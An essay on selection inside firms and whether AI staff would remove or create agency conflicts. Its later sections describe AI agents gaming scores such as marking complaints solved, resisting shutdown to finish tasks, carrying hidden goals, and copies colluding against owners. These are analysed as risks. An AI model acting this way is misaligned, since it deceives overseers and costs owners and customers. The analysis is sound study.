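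Closing one firm in four is much harsher than letting firms grow in proportion to their payoffs, but its effect depends on how many rounds of promotions come first. When *s* is 1, cooperators still rise from 50 to about 60 of 80 if the weakest firm closes after one round, but they fall to about 48 if it closes after three. Real firms usually promote people many times between serious threats to their survival, which makes suppression more important.

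The rise from 50 to 65 also depends on whom the growing firm hires. The original example replaces 5 cooperators and 15 defectors with 20 cooperators. In practice, the 20 people who lost their jobs would look for new ones, and the growing firm might hire them. If it did, and they kept their old habits, the number of cooperators in the industry would still be 50. Competition between firms spreads cooperation only if the successful firm can change the people it hires, or can recognise and reject those it can't change.

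Price's equation holds for any numbers, so only evidence from real firms can show whether *s* is large or small. The equation does show that cooperators won't necessarily become more common even when competition between firms consistently favours them, because the outcome also depends on how far firms suppress selection among their own staff. Sceptics doubt that there is much selection at either level.

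### What a hen house can show about an office

Supporters of the multilevel view often cite an experiment with laying hens. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a line of White Leghorns that Muir began selecting in 1982. Hens that share a cage peck and sometimes kill one another, and the industry usually responded by trimming their beaks. Muir kept each sire family (hens with the same father) together in one cage and either bred from the whole family or rejected it. For comparison, he kept an unselected line of hens in individual cages.

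In the second generation, 68% of the selected hens died within a year. By the sixth, 8.8% did, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer, since survival roughly doubled while the daily rate of laying rose by less than a third. Muir was most surprised by the speed, as most of the gain in survival had come by the third generation.

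A more dramatic version of the story has become popular. In ProSocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), an interview with Muir, the biologist David Sloan Wilson describes a parallel experiment in which Muir bred from the best layer in each cage. In Wilson's account, these hens were bullies, and after several generations only three hens in a cage of nine were left alive. No such line appears in the abstract of the 1996 paper, which covers only the group-selected hens and the control. Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, a companion paper on the birds' behaviour, compared those two stocks with a commercial strain. But Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, write that individual selection started from the same base population and made survival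 worse. The figures for group selection are therefore better supported than the story of the bullying hens.

Wilson recalls that after he lectured on the experiment, a woman told him it described her university department and added, "I have names for those three hens". The department rewarded its members for individual achievements and ignored their joint work. Wilson explains that people had adopted and passed on different practices, with no genetic change. The story is a good illustration of what selection within a firm would look like, but one person's complaint about her colleagues is not a measurement of it.

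The experiment shows that an individual hen's score can depend on how she treats her neighbours, so breeding for high scores can breed for harm. It also shows that selecting whole groups can quickly reverse the harm. Both points could apply to firms that rank employees by personal results. But Muir decided which hens bred, and because he kept or rejected entire families, no hen could gain by outdoing her cage mates. This is equivalent to setting *s* to zero in the example of the four firms. The experiment therefore shows what happens once someone has suppressed selection within the group, but not whether firms manage to do so.

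Muir also made sure that cage mates were alike. In the interview he says that selecting groups of randomly chosen animals doesn't work very well. A later experiment suggests how much the make-up of a group can matter. Muir and colleagues bred quail for weight at 43 days, counting any bird that had died as weighing nothing. Some birds shared a cage with 15 half-siblings and others with 15 birds from different families. The ranking method was the same in both cases, but it took the group's performance into account only when relatives lived together. Over 17 rounds of selection, weight rose by 1.30 grams a round in the family cages and 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. Kinship isn't essential, however. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes earlier experiments in which group selection changed the population size of flour beetles even though the groups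 were random.

If a firm copied Muir by rewarding whole teams, its employees might work less because they would share the credit, as the ten partners did in Holmstrom's model. Muir didn't have this problem because hens don't lay fewer eggs when the whole cage gets the credit. Team rewards can therefore both reduce sabotage and encourage shirking, and which effect is larger will depend on the work.

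Muir also says in the same interview that a pig-breeding company, Newsham Hybrids, used group selection with great success until new owners discarded the animals, complaining that they couldn't stand up for themselves when mixed with ordinary pigs. Cooperative employees could be at the same disadvantage if their firm hires from aggressive competitors. If a firm like those in the example has 19 cooperators and one defector and does nothing to hold him back, defectors will make up more than half the staff after seven rounds.

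### Where shirking, empire building and career concerns fit

Empire building is the closest match to within-firm selection. A manager who doubles the size of her department has twice as many people to train and more deputies to place in good jobs, so more people go on to manage the way she does. If the growth wastes money, the firm bears the loss, much as a body is harmed by a cell that divides when it shouldn't.

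The match is less neat at the top of the firm. A chief executive who makes an overpriced acquisition has no rivals left inside the company, and foresight alone could explain her decision. If firm-level fitness means surviving, growing and having one's practices copied, the purchase may also raise her company's fitness, at least for a while, because the company gets bigger and the acquired staff learn its practices. Both levels of selection could then favour empire building at the owners' expense, and competition between firms would not hold selfish managers in check.

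Shirking benefits the shirker and hurts the team, as in the table of the four firms, but it may not spread. The shirker gains mostly leisure, which doesn't earn promotion. If his boss notices his low output, he is less likely to rise, and his habits should become rarer. Shirking could still become more common if colleagues see that he does little without penalty and copy him, or if hard workers tire of doing his share and resign. It also doesn't have to spread to be common, since Holmstrom's ten partners would slack from their first day.

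Career concerns fit the two-level scheme worst. They are a motive rather than a behaviour, and they often help the firm, whereas cheating by definition harms the group. The reward may also come from outside, since an employee who impresses the market can leave for a better job and take her habits with her. This selects among employees across a whole labour market and tends to make firms more alike, which weakens selection between them. Only a narrower kind of careerism fits well, in which employees do work that looks impressive before its harm to the firm appears, and the firm promotes them early and never goes back to check.

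## The sceptical view: too little selection, at either level

Sceptics of the multilevel view argue that there is too little selection among either firms or employees. Firms grow and fail but pass little on to other firms, so competition may have built very little for selfish employees to undermine. Employees pursue their own interests whether or not anyone copies them.

### Firms go bust, but little builds up

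The writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that companies evolve in any strong sense. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) responds to Perry Metzger's prediction that natural selection would continue wherever competitors for limited resources can pass on their characteristics, and questions how much selection this would produce. He grants that companies compete, sometimes spin off new companies and sometimes die. But he argues that much of a company's character comes from a few people at the top, and a spin-off cannot have a copy of its parent's chief executive.

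If a company has almost nothing in common with its great-great-grandparent, whatever competition favoured four generations ago has been lost. DNA, by contrast, picks up only about one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so a gene with a 3% advantage has time to spread through a population, and a second gene that depends on it can then arise. Yudkowsky puts the time to spread at 768 generations, which matches a common approximation, 2 ln(*N*)/*s*, for a population *N* of 100,000 and an advantage *s* of 0.03. For the same advantage in an industry of 1,000 firms, the formula gives about 460 generations, or 4,600 years if a generation of firms lasts ten years. Even a 30% advantage would need about 500 years.

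Incompetent companies do go bust, so the ones that remain tend to be competent. Yudkowsky calls this a "once-off winnowing" and compares it to the survival of stars. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be visible tonight, but new stars do not copy the ones that lasted.

Yudkowsky measures the difference in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. If nine start-ups in ten fail, survival supplies about 3.3 bits. A complex feature of a company, such as its accounting system, might take hundreds of bits to specify. He concludes that human intelligence supplies nearly all of them.

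If he is right, an embezzler mostly thwarts the plans of owners and managers, and there is little firm-level adaptation for her to damage. The comparison with cancer is then much weaker, because a cancer cell escapes controls that evolved by natural selection over a very long time.

Still, a few bits of selection can matter. A retailer may design eight store formats and keep the one that sells. The designers contributed most of the result, and picking one format out of eight takes only three bits, but the wrong choice might have ruined the company. Nooteboom (2014), in *In What Sense do Firms Evolve?*, also finds evolutionary theory useful to a limited extent for understanding firms, because it neither treats managers as all-powerful strategists nor treats firms as wholly determined by their surroundings.

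### An interest needs no ancestors

Suppose a security company guards 200 warehouses with one night guard each, and 60 of the guards sleep on duty because they are tired and nobody is watching. The guards never meet, and all of them leave within a year. The company hires 200 new guards, and 60 of those sleep too, for the same reasons. The company loses the same amount of money each year, but no guard picked up the habit from another, and sleeping on duty helped nobody get the job.

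Sunburn and skin cancer differ in a similar way. Sunlight can damage millions of skin cells in an afternoon without any of them inheriting the damage from another, whereas a tumour grows as one cell's descendants multiply. Widespread shirking may be more like sunburn, arising separately in each employee.

A single person can have an interest, which is a preference for some outcomes over others, but selection needs a population. A habit can also spread without serving anyone's wishes. If bosses mistake long memos for hard work, people who naturally write long memos will be promoted and their juniors will learn to write them too, even though nobody enjoys writing or reading them.

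Yudkowsky lists seven conditions that together give enough selection to produce complex adaptations. He had companies and self-copying machines in mind, but the conditions can also be applied to behaviour inside a firm.

| Condition | Behaviour inside a firm |
|---|---|
| Things that replicate | Partly holds. Newcomers pick up habits from bosses and colleagues, but people also invent and drop habits on their own. |
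| Substantial variation in characteristics | Holds. Some people share credit and others take it, though hiring and training narrow the range. |
| Substantial variation in reproduction | Holds. A department head may train fifty people in a career, and a night guard may train none. |
| A persistent link between the two | Doubtful. A new boss may punish what the last one rewarded. |
| Faithful inheritance over many generations | Fails. A deputy copies some of what her boss does, and her own deputies copy some of that. |
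| Frequent birth of much of the population | Varies. A call centre replaces its staff much faster than a firm where people stay until they retire. |
| All of this through many rounds | Fails. With a promotion every three years, a thirty-year career has ten rounds. |

How accurately people copy a habit can determine whether it spreads. Suppose that people who take credit for others' work gain 30% more followers in each round than people who don't, and that each of their followers has an 80% chance of copying the habit. While the habit is rare, each round multiplies its share of the staff by 1.3 × 0.8, or 1.04, so it spreads slowly and levels off at about 13%. If the chance of copying is 75%, the habit dies out. If it is 95%, the habit levels off at about 78%.

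In the 95% case, the habit also takes about twelve rounds to spread from a tenth of the staff to half, or about 35 years at three years a round. If credit-takers gain twice as many followers as other people, it takes only about four rounds. Selection within a firm can therefore change the firm much within one career only if selection is strong and copying is fairly faithful.

### Two fights at once, with nothing inherited

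Self-interested people can face the same tension between their own share and the group's success without any selection. *Competition over Personal Resources Favors Contribution to Shared Resources in Human Groups* describes a basic "tug-of-war" model in which each group member's share is proportional to the effort she puts into competing for it. That effort also shrinks the total, so she has to weigh a larger share against a smaller total.

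Müller and Wärneryd (2001), in *Inside versus outside ownership*, apply this kind of reasoning to firms. They cite an English case, *Bentley v. Craven*, in which a partner who bought sugar for his firm secretly sold it his own sugar, which he had bought earlier at a good price, and charged the full market value. Partners can also spend money on lawyers and doctored accounts, or on guarding their share against one another, which, like the sugar sale, only moves money around.

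In the model, *m* partners fight over a surplus *Y*. A partner who spends *r* when total spending is *R* gets a share *r*/*R*, so another dollar of spending brings him (*R* − *r*)*Y*/*R*². He stops when that falls to one dollar. Since the partners are alike, *R* is *mr*, and each spends (*m* − 1)*Y*/*m*². They end up with equal shares, as they would have if nobody had fought, so the spending is wasted. Together they waste a fraction (*m* − 1)/*m* of the surplus, which is half for two partners and 90% for ten.

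Now suppose they sell the firm to an outsider, who does no work and has to fight the insiders for her profits. The insiders conceal the surplus and she tries to prove that it exists. They then fight each other over whatever they have managed to keep. This is a nested contest, and with two insiders and a surplus of $1 million the model gives:

| | Partnership | One outside owner |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders' spending against each other | $500,000 | $100,000 |
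| Insiders' spending against the owner | – | $40,000 |
| Owner's spending against the insiders | – | $160,000 |
| Total waste | $500,000 | $300,000 |

Less is wasted, even with an additional fight. The owner wins 80% of the surplus, so the insiders have much less to fight over, and each relies partly on the other to resist her. Her profit after costs is $640,000. If buyers compete for the firm, they will pay that much for it in advance, and each insider ends up with $350,000 instead of $250,000. Müller and Wärneryd compare her to Hobbes's sovereign, a common enemy who reduces the fighting among everyone else. Holmstrom's outsider also takes money from the team, but to punish it for missing a target.

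The sale also gives insiders less reason to build up skills that are useful only to this firm, because an insider who creates an extra dollar of surplus keeps 25 cents of it in the partnership but only 3 cents under the outside owner. Müller and Wärneryd suggest that this is why law firms and medical practices are often partnerships. The benefit of the sale also shrinks as the number of outside owners grows, because each leaves the fight to the others. With very many outside owners, the insiders waste almost as much as they did in the partnership.

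The same reasoning about an owner also applies to rival firms. Suppose several sales teams compete for a fixed bonus. Each team's share depends on the hours its members spend selling, and each member's share of that depends on the hours he spends claiming credit. With *N* teams of *n* people, each person does best to spend a fraction (*n* − 1)/(*n* − 1/*N*) of his time claiming credit. For teams of two, that is 67% with two teams, 57% with four, and close to 50% with very many. Rivals therefore reduce the infighting, but much of it remains even when competition is fierce. In teams of ten, the fraction never falls below 90%.

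Münster (2004), in *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts*, finds a similar pattern when people can also put effort into production. Members put less effort into fighting each other when the outcome of the contest between groups depends more on each side's effort. He calls this the "group cohesion effect".

The biologists Kern Reeve and Bert Hölldobler also used nested contests, modelling insect colonies as two tugs-of-war, one over resources within a colony and the other between colonies. According to ASU News' *Study reveals insect 'supersociety'* (2007), they concluded that competition between colonies eventually produces a superorganism, a colony whose members work together almost like parts of one body. Hölldobler thinks rivalry among colony members declines as the colony gets larger and better organised. Well-organised colonies then produce more offspring than their neighbours,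 so the genes behind such behaviour spread faster.

Selection takes many generations to fit ants' behaviour to what they gain or lose by conflict, while two law partners can work out what they stand to gain or lose in an afternoon. So if employees stop quarrelling when a competitor threatens their firm, that is not evidence of selection inside the firm, because people who were only responding to what is at stake would do the same.

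### What firms copy

Evolutionary economists have an answer to Yudkowsky's point that chief executives cannot divide. A firm doesn't have to reproduce as a whole if other firms can copy parts of it. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, identify those parts as routines, a group's learned capacities to act together in a certain way. A restaurant's way of handling a full dining room is a routine. It depends on several people responding to each other's cues, and it still exists when the restaurant is closed. Routines can spread when employees change jobs, when consultants teach them or when a firm opens a second plant.

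This answers the point about division, but not the one about faithful copying. Hodgson and Knudsen concede that routines don't last as long as genes and are copied much less accurately. They also think imitation may be harder for firms than for people, because people evolved over millions of years to imitate one another. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, one reader objected that companies can copy a successful idea without anything like biological reproduction. Another replied that few American manufacturers adopted W. Edwards Deming's methods of statistical quality control, despite decades of effort to introduce them. Good practices can evidently spread between firms, but often slowly and only in part.

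Hodgson and Knudsen call the firm an interactor, meaning a cohesive whole whose dealings with its environment determine how many copies its parts leave. They set four minimum conditions:

- If the whole perishes, its component routines almost certainly perish too.
- The routines are part of its structure and deal with the outside world through it.
- Other replicators and interactors usually survive its end, and it usually survives theirs.
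- Its properties determine how many successors its routines can expect.

They argue that a firm meets all four. A team within a firm usually doesn't, because it depends too heavily on the firm and is likely to dissolve if the firm goes bankrupt.

Employees' personal habits aren't components of the firm on this account, because people take them to their next job. A firm's failure therefore removes its routines more reliably than it removes the habits that may have caused it. A tumour, by contrast, almost always dies with the patient. Hodgson and Knudsen make a good case that selection can act on firms, but their argument also suggests that such selection is poor at weeding out selfish people.

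Whether a market selects whole units can also depend on how those units multiply. Schulz (2016), in *Firms, agency, and evolution*, modelled firms and their offices in a competitive market. The market selects firms or offices as collective units in some cases but not others. In the model, an office's success depends on how many of its employees exceed expectations. For the office to be the unit of selection, it has to found new offices, and success has to mean more offices, not just more such employees. The selection acts on offices first, and firms are selected as a by-product.

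A chain of cafés that opens each new branch with staff from its best existing one comes close to meeting these conditions, but a factory that merely gets bigger does not. Schulz therefore supports neither a general claim that markets select firms as wholes nor a general denial of it.

Yudkowsky's seven conditions for building complex adaptations are also stricter than they need to be for some purposes, because selection can do damage without building anything. Another reader of his essay imagined self-copying machines with a separate circuit that stops them from multiplying. If a mutation breaks the circuit in one machine, its descendants multiply without limit after a single step of selection. Cancer cells likewise lose restraints on an existing ability to divide.

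Taking credit or padding a budget is simple compared with designing an accounting system. The shortage of generations is therefore a much stronger objection to firm-level adaptation than to the spread of self-serving habits. Selection can make such a habit common in a few rounds if the rewards are large and people copy it well. It explains little when every newcomer would think of the habit unaided, as with sleeping through a quiet night shift. It may matter more for habits that take some learning, such as padding a budget so that the extra money survives three rounds of review.

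## The case that AI staff would make firms organism-like

Yudkowsky doubted that companies evolve partly because a spin-off cannot have a copy of its parent's chief executive, but it can if the chief executive is software. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel works out what might follow. He developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who according to *You Better Mechanize* founded the company Mechanize to help automate work. The economics blog Marginal Revolution soon quoted the essay with approval in *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025). Patel is only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work, and he assumes AI that can do nearly anything a person can.

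### One manager in every post

In Patel's main example, copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers. They set the strategy for each product, review code, answer customers and negotiate. The human Pichai has no time to oversee 200,000 employees directly, but the AI version can oversee as much as its computing power allows.

Patel argues that such a company has no principal-agent problem, since every employee pursues only Google's profits, and that every employee also has the judgment to see what matters most. These claims are separate, because a devoted manager with poor judgment still loses the firm money, and a shrewd one with her own aims may lose it more.

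Information also gets lost on its way to the top. If five layers of managers each pass on 80% of what matters, the chief executive hears about a third of it. In Patel's firm, a central AI would learn directly from everything its copies see, through summaries, shared internal representations or changes to its weights (the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves). He expects almost no miscommunication. In a footnote, though, he wonders whether firms would still want a narrower channel, because compressing information into a message helps turn it into insight.

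Hitzig (2025) argues that powerful AI weakens a well-known objection to central planning. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that such planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. In Hitzig's view, AI makes central control more feasible and more efficient because it can record local knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads and can process far more of it. This supports Patel's point about information, but it gives no reason to think that AI staff would want what the firm wants.

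### Less conflict and better copying

In Patel's essay, copying fills a firm with staff who have the same aims and also allows the firm to duplicate a successful team or even itself. Either effect could occur without the other. For example, a family workshop whose members would never cheat one another has little conflict, but nobody can reproduce it. If two departments of a software-run company sabotage each other, the company is still easy to reproduce, and the copy will have the same conflict.

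In the four-firm example, less conflict means a smaller *s*, the fraction of a defector's advantage that turns into extra followers. Better copying solves a different problem, that a growing firm may have to hire people with habits formed elsewhere.

Patel's comparison with the history of life is mostly about copying and what evolution can produce with it. He expects automated firms to differ from human ones as complex cells differ from bacteria. Bacteria have stayed simple for three billion years, while complex cells gave rise to organisms with trillions of cells. The biologist Niko McCarty corrected him on a point of biology, but Patel maintains that endosymbiosis, in which one cell came to live inside another, changed what evolution could produce. The comparison is weaker as a model of harmony, because the two cells came from different lineages. A body that grows from a single cell is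 a closer parallel to a firm of copies.

### Why companies do not clone themselves

Patel's claim about copying relies on Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Companies vary and competition selects among them, but they cannot copy themselves. Branwen argues that if they could, every business today might descend from one superbly efficient company of fifty years ago. In practice, a spun-off division may lack whatever made its parent good, and an acquired company keeps its own character.

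Branwen's claim that corporations don't evolve is too strong if Hodgson and Knudsen are right that firms copy one another's routines, however badly. But on both accounts poor copying is a large part of the problem, and AI staff could remove much of it.

If a firm could copy itself in a month, the 30% advantage would spread through an industry of 1,000 firms in less than four years instead of about 500.

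Perfect copying also uses up variation. Once all 1,000 firms are copies of the best one, there are no differences left for competition to act on, so somebody has to create variety on purpose. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes one way to do this with emulations, which are software models of particular human brains. An owner could train thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, and use the best as the template for the next generation. This is selective breeding, like Muir's work with hens, and the results can be only as good as the test.

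### Why a firm with one mind still needs a market

Branwen asks readers to imagine running a business in which the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. That single yes-or-no result would have to guide millions or billions of decisions, from hiring an accountant to choosing a city. Companies therefore use quicker internal measures, such as the number of daily users. But a product can gain users while losing money on each one. Profit and bankruptcy are an "outer" test that is slow but hard to game, and they limit how far a company can go wrong by following the quicker measures.

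In an experiment that Branwen describes, DeepMind used the same arrangement to train AI players for a capture-the-flag video game. Within each match, the players learned from points for actions such as taking flags. Points came often, so learning was fast, but a player could score many points while its team lost. DeepMind therefore also judged the players by who won, and after each set of matches it replaced the weaker ones in a population of 30 with altered copies of the stronger ones. The alterations included changes to how much a player valued each kind of point.

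The outer test has to be hard to switch off. Branwen recounts an attempt to make gloves and socks that would warn leprosy patients and others who cannot feel pain when they were about to hurt themselves. The patients ignored the warnings. When the researchers added electric shocks, some patients turned the device off, did the dangerous thing and turned it back on. An AI management that can rewrite its own targets could evade them in much the same way, but it couldn't escape bankruptcy by doing so.

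Patel agrees that the market must remain as a check. He expects firms to become much larger because exact copies can share information so easily, but he doubts that a single company will inevitably absorb the whole economy. He also asks whether a large AI firm might give more money and computing power to its best-performing departments. That would bring something like the market's test inside the firm, along with some of the rivalry that copying was supposed to end.

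### What having no private interests would require

AI staff would have no private interests only if they had no leisure, pay or career to protect, shared one objective, and had no stake in their own continuation.

AI staff with no leisure, pay or career to protect would avoid many familiar agency problems. An AI agent doesn't get tired of loading a truck, and it need not turn down a good project for fear of looking foolish. But career concerns also make people work, and without them the employee in Holmstrom's two-year model would make no effort. AI staff who want nothing for themselves will therefore serve the firm only if something else directs them to.

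Holmstrom's model of ten partners, who each stopped at an effort of 0.1, shows what a shared objective is worth. Suppose each partner gives every other partner's net gain a weight *w* relative to his own. In a team of *n*, he works until

*a* = 1/*n* + *w*(*n* − 1)/*n*

If *w* is 1, everyone works at the efficient level of 1 without an outsider or monitoring, and each partner nets the maximum of 0.5. If *w* is one half, effort is 0.55 and each partner nets about 0.40, compared with 0.095 when everyone is selfish. AI staff would therefore not have to be perfectly devoted to make a large difference.

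The objective does have to be the same one, however, and identical wishes are not enough. Two copies who each want "my department" to grow want different things. Or suppose two copies face the payoffs from the example of the four firms. If each cares only about its own earnings, it gains 5 by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect. If each cares about their combined earnings, cooperating adds 5 to the total whatever the other does, so both cooperate. (Some philosophers argue that selfish copies would cooperate too, because each can expect the other to choose as it does. That expectation becomes less safe once the copies have had different experiences.)

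The condition about continuation matters because the cheapest way to use software is often to delete it after each task. A firm could save an emulation when it is rested and alert, run a copy for an hour's work, then delete that copy and start a fresh one. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on short tasks, but a copy that cared about its own future would rather escape. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

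Shulman argues that some people already have values that would make their emulations willing to sacrifice themselves. A soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life. Even someone who cares only about her own future copies has a reason to make them unselfish, because if she cares equally about two of them, she will want them to care equally about each other. Shulman also expects competition to favour superorganisms, which are groups of copies willing to make such sacrifices. If wages fell until they barely covered the cost of computers, superorganisms that were modestly more productive could outbid self-concerned emulations for hardware.

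### Copies that care about themselves

The economist Robin Hanson is less convinced that copies would act as one. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) describes an economy run by emulations, or ems. A new copy has the same memories and mental habits as the original, but their experiences differ from then on. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. He expects ems to trust their clans more than people today trust an identical twin, but he also expects clans to keep their members from arguing or competing, which would be unnecessary if copying removed all rivalry. Because two copies are alike, they may become rivals for the same job or for more time on scarce hardware.

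Copies may also be loyal to their clan rather than their employer. Hanson expects clan nepotism to be a worse problem than family nepotism is today. He thinks clans' reputations, and their investments in the firms they work for, would help keep staff working usefully instead of gaming the firm's evaluations. In Overcoming Bias' *Cooperate or Specialize*, he adds that industrial economies gave up the close cooperation of family clans for flexibility and a better match of people to jobs. For the same reasons, firms that employ ems would avoid relying on any one clan, whereas Patel's Google gives every management job to a single clan.

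Copies could also develop new values over time. Shulman proposes to prevent this by deleting each copy after a short time and restarting from the saved original. Hanson objects in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that this would greatly reduce innovation. Copies get better at different jobs by adapting to them, and there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. He adds that even staff with identical values can coordinate badly.

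Patel's merging is meant to avoid this dilemma by keeping what the copies learn without keeping the copies separate. It would have to keep what a purchasing manager has learned about suppliers but drop her belief that purchasing deserves a bigger budget. Hanson's objection loses much of its force if firms can do this. Otherwise, they will have to choose between keeping staff loyal and letting them improve.

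Hanson's argument also depends a good deal on human nature. Econlib (2016) notes that *The Age of Em* often reasons by analogy, predicting that ems will do what people do in the same situation since they are copies of people. Patel explicitly excludes emulations, and the AI systems he has in mind need not share people's desire to outlive their tasks. *The Selfish Machine* compares the development of AI systems to the domestication of animals, in which people with foresight choose traits such as docility, so even a ruthless market need not favour selfish systems. Hanson's argument therefore shows only that copying does not guarantee a shared objective, and AI staff might still get one from how people select and train them.

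Firms could also automate without anything like a copied manager. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history that its author does not offer as a prediction, companies automate one workflow at a time and use specialised systems for brief tasks. A system that runs for a minute to check an invoice is unlikely to have career interests to protect. But this kind of firm also lacks a single mind to give it a common objective, so that objective has to come from whoever designs the workflows.

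### The gap between managers and owners

Patel makes one large exception to his claim about agency costs. He expects the principal-agent problem between shareholders and AI managers to get worse, because the managers would know everything about the company while the shareholders would know as little as they do now.

Unity among the staff would end quarrels inside the firm, but it could widen this gap further. In Müller and Wärneryd's model, the outside owner did well partly because each of the two insiders relied on the other to resist her. If the insiders act as one and want the surplus for themselves, the owner wins only half of the $1 million, spends $250,000 to get it, and ends up with $250,000 instead of $640,000. If the insiders want nothing for themselves, there is no contest and she gets the whole $1 million. A united staff can therefore be much better or much worse for an owner than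 a divided one, depending on whether it really shares her objective.

Shareholders could use AI to check the managers, so they may not stay as ignorant as Patel assumes. In *Looking back from 2041*, all but two small countries still require companies to have human directors, but the directors increasingly leave their work to AI systems. Shareholders would then depend on one AI system to find out whether another was acting in their interests.

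## The case that AI staff would bring new conflicts

Patel's automated Google is harmonious because every copy pursues the company's profits. But somebody has to give the copies that aim, and training, repeated copying, the software's supplier or the firm's remaining human staff could each distort it. New conflicts could therefore arise even if AI staff never get tired or ask for a raise.

### An objective that nobody can write down in full

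Developers often train AI systems with a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) trace the alignment problem to the gap between this rule and what people value. They compare the rule to an incomplete contract, which doesn't specify what to do in every situation. Contracts between people are usually incomplete too, perhaps unavoidably.

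Suppose a firm scores its AI customer-service staff on how many complaints they close. An agent can solve a complaint in ten minutes, which is worth $5 to the firm, or close it in one minute with a useless reply, which costs the firm $2 in goodwill. If it solves complaints, it scores 6 an hour and earns the firm $30. If it sends useless replies, it scores 60 and loses the firm $120. The harder the agent works at raising its score, the more the firm loses, even though the agent isn't lazy and has no private use for a high score.

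In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a flat salary can solve a similar problem, because the employee is then willing to divide her day as her boss asks. An AI agent that has learned only to raise one score lacks that willingness.

People fill the gaps in their contracts with what they know about law, custom and their colleagues' expectations. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI that can do the same. This is more realistic than it was in 2018, because language models learn a lot about ordinary expectations from human writing. An AI agent that understands what a complaints department is for might refuse to send useless replies, even if those replies score well.

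Some instructions leave many decisions to the agent. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) discusses a test proposed by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI agent is told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction does not specify which website to use, which customers to approach or what kinds of marketing are acceptable. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be unsure of their principal's goals, so that they ask when an instruction is unclear. But a manager who gets 100 questions a day and spends five minutes on each has no time for anything else. She will eventually let the AI staff guess, and their wrong guesses are an agency cost even though nobody acted selfishly.

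### Why a bonus would not help

Firms usually deal with an employee's private interests by paying her for good results, which works because she wants the money. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who point out that "robots don't necessarily care about money". Offering the AI agent in the complaints department 1% of the profits would not change how it does its job, and the threat of fines, prison or disgrace would not deter it.

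A developer could try to make an AI agent care about its own bank balance, but the agent would then have a reason to pad invoices or favour customers who tipped it. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflict that agency law is meant to solve. Dismissal has a similar drawback. The threat of a shutdown would deter an AI agent that valued its own freedom, but that agent would also have a reason to resist it.

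The rewards that developers use in training work differently from pay. A bonus gives an employee a reason to act without changing who she is. A training reward changes the AI agent itself, making it more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. No bonus is needed if the developer has chosen the right measure, but if the measure is wrong, a larger reward only reinforces the wrong behaviour.

Hadfield and Koh (2025) acknowledge in *An Economy of AI Agents* that, while most people dislike work, designers can in principle choose rewards that leave an AI agent no temptation to shirk. Firms could then save what they spend on monitoring for shirking. But such rewards would not correct a badly chosen objective. Nor would they correct incompetence, which Kolt thinks is often the real problem with AI agents. For example, a stronger incentive would not help an AI agent that misstates a company's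 refund policy because it has never encountered such a case.

### Goals that training leaves behind

Even with a well-chosen reward, an AI agent may learn to pursue a different goal. Hadfield and Koh write that although AI agents are optimizers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, then adjust its behaviour with further training. They don't program its goals directly, so they have to infer those goals from what it does.

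Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to put security flaws into the code it wrote. The model then also gave dangerous advice on unrelated subjects, which it had not done before and which nobody had trained it to do. For example, it suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. Similarly, AI sales staff who have learned to play down a product's faults might also play down problems in their reports to the firm's board.

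An AI agent could also come to have a reason to keep itself running, even if it doesn't fear death. If its task is to finish a bridge design by Friday and the firm plans to delete it on Thursday, staying in operation would help it finish. Kolt notes that some researchers expect resistance to shutdown to arise this way, without anyone deliberately building it in.

However, a stray tendency may not be stable enough to count as a private interest. A manager who builds an empire has to want much the same thing for years, and Hadfield and Koh cite research that questions whether language models have stable preferences. According to Kolt, there is limited but growing evidence that current AI agents pursue self-interest. Firms can also test an AI agent thousands of times under identical conditions before they give it a job, which they cannot do with a person.

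But tests reveal only the faults they are designed to find, and a missed fault does more harm when the model is copied. One dishonest manager is a problem in one department, but if a firm fills every management post with copies of a model that has a hidden goal, all its managers share that goal. They may then cooperate at the owners' expense, like united insiders in Müller and Wärneryd's contest.

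### Selection among prompts and copies

A firm could also create a conflict by how it chooses among its AI staff. It is likely to keep and copy the prompts (written instructions), stored memories and fine-tuned versions that score well and discard the rest, which meets all the conditions for selection.

Suppose 1% of a firm's AI agents have a line in their instructions that games the score, for example by marking a complaint as solved before the customer has replied. In each round, the firm makes 10% more copies of them than of the others. The ratio of gaming to honest AI agents starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.1 each round, so they make up half the staff after *t* rounds, where

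1.1*ᵗ* = 99, which gives *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48

If the firm does this every week, it takes less than a year:

| Week | Share of AI agents that game the score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 13 | 3% |
| 26 | 11% |
| 39 | 29% |
| 52 | 59% |

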